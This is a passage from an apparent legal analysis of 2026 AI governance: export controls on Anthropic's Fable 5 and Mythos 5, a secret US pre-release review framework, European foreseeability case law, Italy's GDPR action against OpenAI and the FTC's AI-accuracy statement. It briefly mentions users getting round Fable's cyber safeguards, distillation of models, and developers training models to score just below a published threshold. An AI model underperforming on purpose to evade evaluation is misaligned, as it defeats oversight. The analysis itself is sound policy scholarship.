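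The two sides disagreed about the danger, which bears on whether the order was necessary but not on whether the department had the power to issue it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get round Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It added that it supported a power to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent statutory process.

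Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Everyone else still needed one, and Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, without conceding that the department had lacked the power to impose them. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

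### The provisions Lutnick cited

The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It cited two provisions, and neither is a comfortable fit.

One provision was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau may tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for this fear, but finds no precedent for using the provision to restrict every foreign person. The department could answer that a Chinese or Russian agency can open an account through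 a third country. That might justify covering users outside the listed countries, but it is a poor reason for covering Anthropic's own engineers.

The other provision was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required. Congress therefore expected letters of this general kind. But the provision applies only to technologies that the government has first identified as emerging or foundational, using a process the Act prescribes.

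In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that they understood the Act to require. If it had not, they asked what authority it had for skipping them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. That may well be correct for an ordinary letter about a shipment of chips, but it does not answer the members' question about how the government had come to classify the two models as an emerging technology.

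### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if both provisions applied, they would let the department control only exports and similar transfers. So the order could stop a customer in Toronto from using Fable 5 only if Anthropic exports something when its servers answer the customer's question.

The regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even though nothing crosses a border. In these cases, the department therefore had to show that letting somebody use a model "releases" it.

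The argument is easiest to make for a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers learned in training. Anybody with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so giving them to a foreign engineer at Anthropic looks like a release of technology. The Biden administration set a partial precedent in January 2025 by putting some model weights on the control list, though the Trump administration later abandoned that rule. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, and Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not reach them.

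A customer receives only answers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed analysis of the order, says that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau had also told cloud-computing companies, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter.

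Congress seems to have shared this understanding. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. A pending bill is weak evidence of what an existing statute means, since legislators sometimes want only to remove doubt. Still, the bill would have been largely unnecessary if everybody had thought the bureau already had this power.

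The government's best reply is that access allows *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can then acquire some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. On this view, access gradually leaks the technology, and the bureau may treat the leak as a release.

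Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people mostly cannot read. The rule on deemed exports covers source code and expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every use of a model a release. Distillation also takes very many queries, so the argument from distillation would support a limit on bulk use much better than a ban on individual users.

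Rozenshtein suggests another route, which avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's answer might qualify if, for example, it told the user how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, and Anthropic clearly releases the model's answers to users. This could justify controlling some answers. But Lutnick's order named the models, not any type of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help to build. The Turkish orders had a similar weakness, since a power over particular content cannot easily justify closing a whole service.

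Treasury sanctions would not have been an easier legal basis. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and the Treasury has already used them to restrict cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", though he too doubted that remote use is an export. Now that the letter's contents are known, the department's authority looks fairly strong for employees who handle the weights but weak for customers, who were nearly everyone the order affected.

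### Legion's lawsuit

One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It is an American company that makes litigation technology and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the model was integral to building and running its platform. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

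A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted but made a ruling on the export question harder to obtain. American judges usually won't rule on the legality of an order that no longer affects anybody. They can make an exception if the government ended the order voluntarily and could easily repeat it, and Legion had some evidence that this exception applied. In his June letter Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the restrictions, and in July Kessler told Congress that developers who stayed outside the voluntary review scheme now knew the bureau had tools to restrict their models.

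The 2018 Act also makes such a letter harder to challenge. It exempts export-control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that officials breached the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers, but judges apply a strict test to the second claim. A developer could therefore lose even if its reading of the regulations is better.

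### How American courts read old statutes

For forty years, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) helped agencies make arguments of this kind by requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still give some weight to an agency's opinion, especially one it has held consistently. But the Commerce Department had consistently held since 2009 that remote use is not an export, so its past opinion could count against a new claim that remote use is one.

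*Loper Bright* does not settle the matter, partly because it relied on the Administrative Procedure Act and partly because the disputed word, "release", is in a regulation. Courts still give agencies some deference when they interpret their own ambiguous regulations, but in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court refused to extend that deference to a new interpretation that unfairly surprises the people it affects. This limit brings American law quite close to a foreseeability test.

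The major questions doctrine is stricter because it requires clear authority from Congress, not just a plausible reading of an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the agency that power, and noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme.

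In February 2026, the Supreme Court again considered a new use of an old statute, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from most of the world under IEEPA, a 1977 statute that lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency. The Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which he said has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, but only two other justices joined him on this point. The remaining three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

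Lawyers could use these cases against the June order. The department relied on an export statute for power over the use of AI models, had never used the statute that way before, and acted while Congress was considering a bill to grant a very similar power. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to withdraw. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download.

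The government would have reasonable answers to a challenge under the major questions doctrine. Congress created export controls to keep dangerous technology from foreign rivals, whereas tariffs are a form of tax, and the Constitution assigns taxation to Congress. The order affected two products of one company for 18 days. Since *Learning Resources* produced no majority on foreign affairs, a lower court could still hesitate to apply the doctrine to a national security measure. The order seems more vulnerable on the ordinary meaning of "export" and "release" than under the doctrine.

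### Having a power and being expected to use it

Under these American doctrines, courts decide whether Congress gave an agency a certain power, not whether the people affected could have expected officials to use it as they did. The answers often coincide, because a strained reading of a statute tends to surprise people too. But they can differ, as in *Ben Faiza*. The French courts, which have final authority over the meaning of French law, held that Article 81 gave the investigating judge the power to order GPS tracking. The European Court still found a breach, because people could not tell from Article 81 when a judge might order tracking or what limits applied.

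In the tariff case, the president announced the tariffs in published orders, so importers could look up what they owed, but the orders were unlawful because Congress had not authorised them. Publication would not have saved the tariffs under the European test either. Without a valid power, they would have had no legal basis, and a court would not have needed to consider foreseeability.

If an American court had instead upheld the June order on the ground that access to a model is a release, the order could still fail the European standard, which does not bind the United States. Anthropic's lawyers would have found that the bureau's published opinions supported the opposite view, that nobody had used the power against a hosted model, and that section 744.22 concerned foreign military intelligence.

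The government could reply that in *Sunday Times* it was enough for the publisher to foresee a risk. Anthropic knew that its models had unusual cyber capabilities, that the 2018 Act covered emerging technologies, and that an earlier administration had tried to control weights. A well-advised developer could probably have foreseen a licence requirement for sending weights abroad, but would have found it much harder to foresee one for answering a Canadian's question. Legion could foresee even less, since its access depended on a letter addressed to somebody else.

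## Accessibility: unpublished rules and voluntary review of models

Legion lost access to Fable 5 because of a letter it could not at first read. This is a problem of accessibility, which concerns whether people can find a rule, whereas foreseeability concerns what they can learn from it.

A rule can meet one requirement and fail the other. In *Ben Faiza*, Article 81 of the French code was public but contained almost nothing about GPS tracking. *Lumba* (2011) involved the opposite problem. The British Home Office's published policy presumed that foreign prisoners awaiting deportation should be released at the end of their sentences, but between 2006 and 2008 officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. The secret rule was clear and easy to apply, but a prisoner's lawyer who relied on the published one would have prepared the wrong case. The UK Supreme Court held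 that detaining people under the secret policy was unlawful.

The US government's review of frontier models before release raises the same problem, because only officials and some companies have seen the document containing the rules.

### Secret rules for intercepted messages

In *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008), three civil liberties groups complained that the Ministry of Defence had intercepted calls, faxes and emails between Britain and Ireland in the 1990s. They said a facility in Cheshire could monitor 10,000 telephone channels at once. The government would not confirm this. The Interception of Communications Act 1985, which Parliament had passed after *Malone*, allowed a single warrant from a minister to cover all the commercial undersea cables between Britain and the rest of Europe.

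The Act also required the minister to make arrangements against misuse of the intercepted material. The minister did so, and an independent commissioner reported every year that he was satisfied with the arrangements. But the public could not read them, and the government argued that publishing them would damage intelligence work.

The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to privacy because British law had not shown the public how officials selected, shared, stored and destroyed what they intercepted. The commissioner's reports did not solve this, since he could not reveal the arrangements. The judges also noted that Germany had put comparable rules in a statute, and that Britain had since published much of its own system in a code of practice. A government could therefore publish some details without endangering national security.

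The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the UK's intelligence agencies. It considered a similar problem after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. Liberty and other groups asked what rules governed British agencies when they obtained intercepted messages from the United States. After a hearing that the claimants could not attend, the government disclosed a short summary of its internal rules. Broadly, agencies could request raw intercepts only if a British warrant covered the messages, or if they could not feasibly carry out the interception themselves and were not trying to get round British law.

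In December 2014 the tribunal held that the system was lawful now that the public knew this much. In February 2015 it ruled that the system had breached the Convention until the disclosure. The agencies' rules had not changed, so publication alone had made the system lawful.

The tribunal found it enough that the public knew the government's internal rules existed and had an adequate indication of their content, and that independent bodies supervised the agencies. The government did not have to publish the rules in full. This is a fairly generous standard, and a summary that a government writes during a lawsuit is a poor substitute for legislation. But the government later put the rules into a public code, and in 2021 the European Court accepted the sharing system.

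These rulings let a government keep operational detail secret, such as its targets, equipment and techniques. *Malone* had already established that people need not be able to predict when the police will tap their telephones, since suspects would then stop using them. But the government must publish the criteria and limits of the power, so that people can learn who can become a target, who decides, and what happens to the material afterwards.

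A government can also publish technical rules in a way that suits specialists. In *Groppera Radio AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a radio company complained that Switzerland had not printed the international broadcasting rules in its official collection of laws. The European Court found the rules accessible because a note in the collection explained where to consult or buy them, and a broadcaster could be expected to do so. An AI developer can be expected to make a similar effort, but only if the government provides the rules on request.

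### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is public, but it told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also told them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

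The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, David Sacks was one of two advisers who pushed for that clause. He also secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary design, although some officials wanted to make the review mandatory.

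The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, or a trusted partner. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before a model goes to the trusted partners, not before it goes to the public. The order does not limit how long the partners can then have exclusive access to the model.

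OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a review of this kind before the framework was finished. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release, but the government issued no public order when it did so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

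### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but refused to describe its contents. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials discussed the framework with more than a dozen companies at the White House. Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the framework covers only closed models and that the White House confirmed it would give the details only to companies at the meeting. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

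On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The first release was 132 pages long, but officials had blacked out almost all of it, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them. The records include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and 28 messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. The messages identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. So officials were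 clearing named partners while the public could not read the rules for choosing them.

The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption that protects only properly classified records. Its use of that exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have later classified all or part of the document. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal, and the government does not appear to have published the framework since.

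The White House has been more open about a separate agreement. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed voluntary commitments on internal controls and independent audits. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments are "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that, under dates announced on 3 December, the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses the first deadline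 will not have broken the law.

### Whether developers can refuse the review

The accessibility requirement protects developers only if the review interferes with their rights, so the government has good reason to insist that the review is voluntary.

Some evidence supports this. The order disclaims any licensing power and sets no penalty for staying out. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. Developers also seem to have had some bargaining power, since press reports suggest that officials first planned a 90-day review and cut it to 30 days to satisfy the industry.

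A developer may also take part for its own reasons, so its participation doesn't prove that officials pressured it. Government testers may find dangerous flaws that the company missed, and their involvement may reassure customers. Just Security suggests that large developers may also join because the scheme can strengthen their position against smaller rivals. OpenAI has even said it wants mandatory evaluations.

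The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replies that the scheme is effectively licensing. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It also sees the order against Anthropic as an implied threat to any developer that refuses. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary terms could become obligations in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao's outlet that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

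The criteria for real consent mostly favour the critics in the case of GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department had just given Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, ninety minutes to comply with the June order. Altman made clear that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch. No developer is publicly known to have refused such a request and released its model on schedule. However, there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and the delay lasted only 12 days.

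"Licensing" is still a slight exaggeration, because a true licensing law makes it an offence to release a product without permission, and OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But that freedom means much less if the department can send an is-informed letter the same day. A developer with a powerful closed model therefore has a fairly strong argument that a request to delay release is an interference, and that the developer should be able to read the rules behind the request.

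Customers and competitors have a weaker claim. Nobody has a general right to early access to a private company's product, and most people who waited 12 days for GPT-5.6 could use another model in the meantime. An excluded security company may lose business to a rival on the trusted list without learning why it was excluded. That is a good reason to publish the criteria, but the exclusion may not interfere with the company's rights.

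### Which parts of the framework could be public

If a court applied the European test to the review, the government's best argument would rest on the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's ruling. The government could argue that the executive order gives an adequate indication of the secret rules because it discloses that a review exists, what risk it concerns and who designates a model. This argument would probably fail because the summary that satisfied the tribunal also explained when an agency could make a request and how it had to treat the material, and independent bodies supervised the agencies. The order has no comparable rules on choosing partners or ending a restricted release, and it creates no independent supervisor. Protect Democracy says that even Congress has not seen the framework.

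The government could also rely on *Groppera* and argue that the companies concerned have read the rules. That may be a good answer to a company that attended the August meeting, but not to a start-up that was not invited and cannot obtain a copy.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmark. If officials published the test questions, the answers could end up in a model's training data, and scores would no longer mean much. A developer could also train its model to score just below a published threshold. An attacker could study the tests to find kinds of attack that officials do not look for. These are operational details, and Protect Democracy does not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

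Secrecy about the threshold can still disadvantage small developers. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers that they will probably have to ask the government whether a model is covered. That works for a large company with contacts in Washington, but a small one may not realise that it should ask. The government could reduce this problem by publishing a general description, for example that the review covers models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help. Attackers would learn very little from it, since developers already advertise and discuss these abilities.

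Most of the other elements are criteria or limits, not operational details:

| Element | What the public knows | Could the government publish it safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and exact threshold | Only that they concern cyber capabilities | Probably not |
| Types of model covered | Press reports of an exemption for open models | Yes |
| Length of the review | Up to 30 days for the government, with no stated limit on the partners' early access | Yes |
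| Criteria for trusted partners | Nothing | Yes |
| Names of trusted partners | No official list | Some of them, perhaps after release |
| Officials' handling of the model | A general promise of confidentiality and security | Yes, except for security details |
| Consequences of refusing, and ways to appeal | Nothing | Yes |
| Legal authority | No specific statute | Yes |

The partners' names are the hardest item to judge. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, and a hostile intelligence service could use a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. Neither reason applies to the criteria. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria the excluded party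 could not easily show that officials had broken their own rules.

The handling rules matter for a reason similar to the one in *Liberty*. A developer needs to know who in the government can use its model, whether they can copy it, and when their access ends. The developer may learn this privately, but its customers cannot, and the rules matter to them if the government receives any of their data along with the model. The rules also matter to foreign governments. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which could affect the UK's AI Security Institute.

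Naming the legal authority would do the least harm, because governments can cite a statute without revealing their lawyers' advice, which they can reasonably keep confidential. The only record the government identified on this point is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Publishing the framework would not by itself give officials a legal basis for using it to hold back a release that a developer wanted to make.

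## Foreseeability: how precise a broad rule must be

A rule can be easy to find and still not make clear what people must do. Regulators and campaigners have used very broad clauses against AI developers, such as a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices and a requirement for "appropriate" measures to protect personal data. The *Sunday Times* test requires only reasonable foreseeability, so breadth alone does not make such a clause inadequate. The European Court of Human Rights has worked out how much precision is enough through cases about a radio station, vitamin tablets, a fox hunt and a Facebook page.

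### Who has to understand the rule

In *Groppera*, the Swiss radio case, the judges held that how precise a rule must be depends largely on its content, the field it covers, and the number and status of the people it addresses. They therefore expected a cross-border broadcaster to cope with more than a thousand pages of technical regulations, with the help of advisers if necessary.

Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager in the French town of Sens, had a harder rule to interpret. Only pharmacists could sell medicinal products, which French law defined to include any substance "presented for treating or preventing disease". Cantoni sold vitamin C, surgical alcohol and hydrogen peroxide. Local pharmacists complained, and in 1988 a court fined him 10,000 francs. Lower courts disagreed about whether such products were medicines. The appeal court in Douai treated vitamin C as a medicine in April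 1987 and decided the opposite ten months later.

In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court unanimously upheld the conviction. It accepted the grey areas that come with any general definition, as long as the definition is clear in the large majority of cases. Since 1957, France's highest criminal court had never upheld a ruling that a product of this kind was not medicinal, and the European Court treated this as decisive. It added that professionals are used to proceeding cautiously, so a supermarket manager with proper legal advice should have seen "a real risk of prosecution".

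Frontier developers resemble Groppera and Cantoni, since they are few, specialised and able to pay for excellent lawyers. But the same broad clauses apply to a two-person company that builds an app on somebody else's model, and it would be unfair to expect that company to do as much legal research.

Legal advice is little help when a rule does not describe the conduct it covers. In March 1993 Joseph Hashman and Wanda Harrup blew a horn and shouted to draw hounds away from a fox hunt in Dorset. A court found that they had neither committed nor threatened a breach of the peace, but it still made them promise to be "of good behaviour" for a year or forfeit £100. English courts could do this to people whose conduct was "wrong rather than right in the judgment of the majority of contemporary fellow citizens". The British government argued that this breadth let the law follow changing social standards.

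In *Hashman and Harrup v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that an order to be of good behaviour for a year was too vague, because it prohibited behaviour that most citizens would consider wrong without describing that behaviour. The Court contrasted this with an Austrian offence of conduct "likely to cause annoyance", which is also broad but identifies the conduct by its effect. Judge Baka dissented because he thought that people who had deliberately disrupted a hunt knew what they had to stop doing. They may have known this about hunting, but the order also covered everything else they did that year.

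A rule can also be clear in general before anyone has applied it to a particular technology. A French court convicted Julien Sanchez, a local politician of the far-right Front National, because he had not promptly deleted other people's hateful comments from the Facebook page he used for an election campaign. The court treated him as the page's "producer" under a 1982 law on audiovisual communication, although there was no earlier ruling on a politician's Facebook page. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court accepted the conviction. It reasoned that every rule must be applied for a first time, and that the answer to a new legal question can meet the foreseeability requirement if it is "one of the possible and reasonably foreseeable interpretations".

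The amount of existing law explains why this result differs from *Ben Faiza*, where the French government lost partly because no court had considered GPS tracking before. Before *Sanchez*, legislators had amended the 1982 law in 2009 to deal with online comments, and in 2010 France's highest criminal court had overturned the acquittal of a blog's administrator because the lower court had not considered whether he was a producer. Sanchez's lawyer could apply the blog ruling to a Facebook page, whereas Ben Faiza's lawyer had only a clause about useful investigative acts. Even so, *Sanchez* was close to the limit of foreseeability. Judge Kūris wrote in his concurring opinion that he saw much merit in a dissenting colleague's doubts on that point.

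A developer's lawyer can apply these cases to a broad clause by trying to predict what the clause requires the company to do, what will lead somebody to enforce it, and what sanctions can follow.

### Data protection and ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a technical fault in ChatGPT caused a data breach. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 EU law that does not mention language models. On 11 April it suspended the ban and set conditions. ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy more visible and to give people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15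 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

Some of the duties were easy to predict. The GDPR requires a company to report most data breaches to the authority within 72 hours where feasible, and the Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it. The regulation also requires a company to have one of six legal bases for processing personal data. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified any of them before it started training its models, and a competent lawyer could have warned the company about that in 2022. It was much harder to predict which basis a regulator would accept for training on huge amounts of text from the internet. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for having no system to check users' ages, under articles that require only "appropriate" measures. A lawyer could have foreseen the risk to children, but not how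 strict an age check the authority would want.

*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) explains that the Garante opened its investigation after press reports about the fault, so the trigger was partly luck. The sanctions were the most foreseeable part, because the GDPR expressly lets authorities ban processing and fine the most serious breaches up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

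On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance, annulled the decision imposing the fine because the Garante was no longer the right authority. A company with a single base in the EU deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches. The GDPR does not explicitly provide for a change of lead authority during a case, but under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings national regulators together, unfinished cases move to the new lead authority.

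The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were already complete by February 2024. The judge said this distinction had no legal basis and would make it uncertain which authority was competent. She treated the 2019 opinion as an authoritative guide, though not as binding law. Published guidance had therefore made the outcome on the deciding issue fairly predictable, and OpenAI had interpreted it better than the regulator had. Still, the outcome was not obvious, since the judge made each side pay its own costs partly because the questions were new.

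The judgment did not clarify the broader duties. The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026). It also did not need to rule on OpenAI's complaint that part of the Garante's decision breached the principles of legality and certainty. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as Europe's only one of its kind and adds that the Garante had already removed the decision from its website. Almost three years after the Garante's temporary ban, other developers therefore still had no court ruling on what makes a training process lawful. They have learned more from the European Data Protection Board, which published an opinion in December 2024 on when a developer can rely on its own legitimate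 interests to train a model.

### The Federal Trade Commission and "deceptive" outputs

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", is broader still. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress have narrowed both terms. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. These definitions identify conduct by its effects, so they would probably pass the test in *Hashman*.

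American judges have taken a similar view. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company whose systems had been hacked three times argued that Section 5 did not specify how it had to protect customers' data. A federal appeals court held that the company had fair notice, and pointed out that the FTC had published complaints against other companies with similar weaknesses.

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gave the clause a new purpose by directing the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, which the state has since revised, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

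The FTC responded on 1 July 2026 with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It argued that a developer could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect, even to comply with state law. Truthful disclosure of the model's aims may avoid the problem. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would not pursue wrong answers that result from real technical limits, the blocking of illegal content, or the prevention of cyberattacks.

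Part of this was foreseeable. A lawyer could have said in 2025 that a shopping assistant misleads customers, just as a false advertisement would, if it secretly favours products whose makers pay its developer. But the FTC's earlier work on AI had largely concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the law firm Steptoe calls the proposal a significant new theory because it extends deception to how a company designs its model.

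A developer could hardly have predicted that obeying a state legislature might count as deceiving its customers. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replied that complying with consumer protection laws is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override those laws. The second objection is strong because a policy statement does not bind judges, who since *Loper Bright* decide the best reading of a statute for themselves. But until a court rules, a developer in Colorado has to decide whether the state or the FTC poses the greater risk. Disclosure may let the developer satisfy both, provided it can determine how much to disclose.

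The trigger is even less certain because it depends on the agency's priorities, which in this case the president chose. The digital rights group EFF (2026) warned that the proposal's vagueness and its origin in a presidential order would make it easy for officials to put informal pressure on developers. By October the FTC was reportedly using its powers for a different purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The FTC can consistently want models to be accurate and not to break into other people's computers, but nobody could have predicted from the words "unfair or deceptive" which concern would come first.

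Limits on penalties reduce the unfairness somewhat. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 itself. It first obtains an order telling the company what to do, and the company faces penalties if it disobeys.

### The suit to stop frontier development

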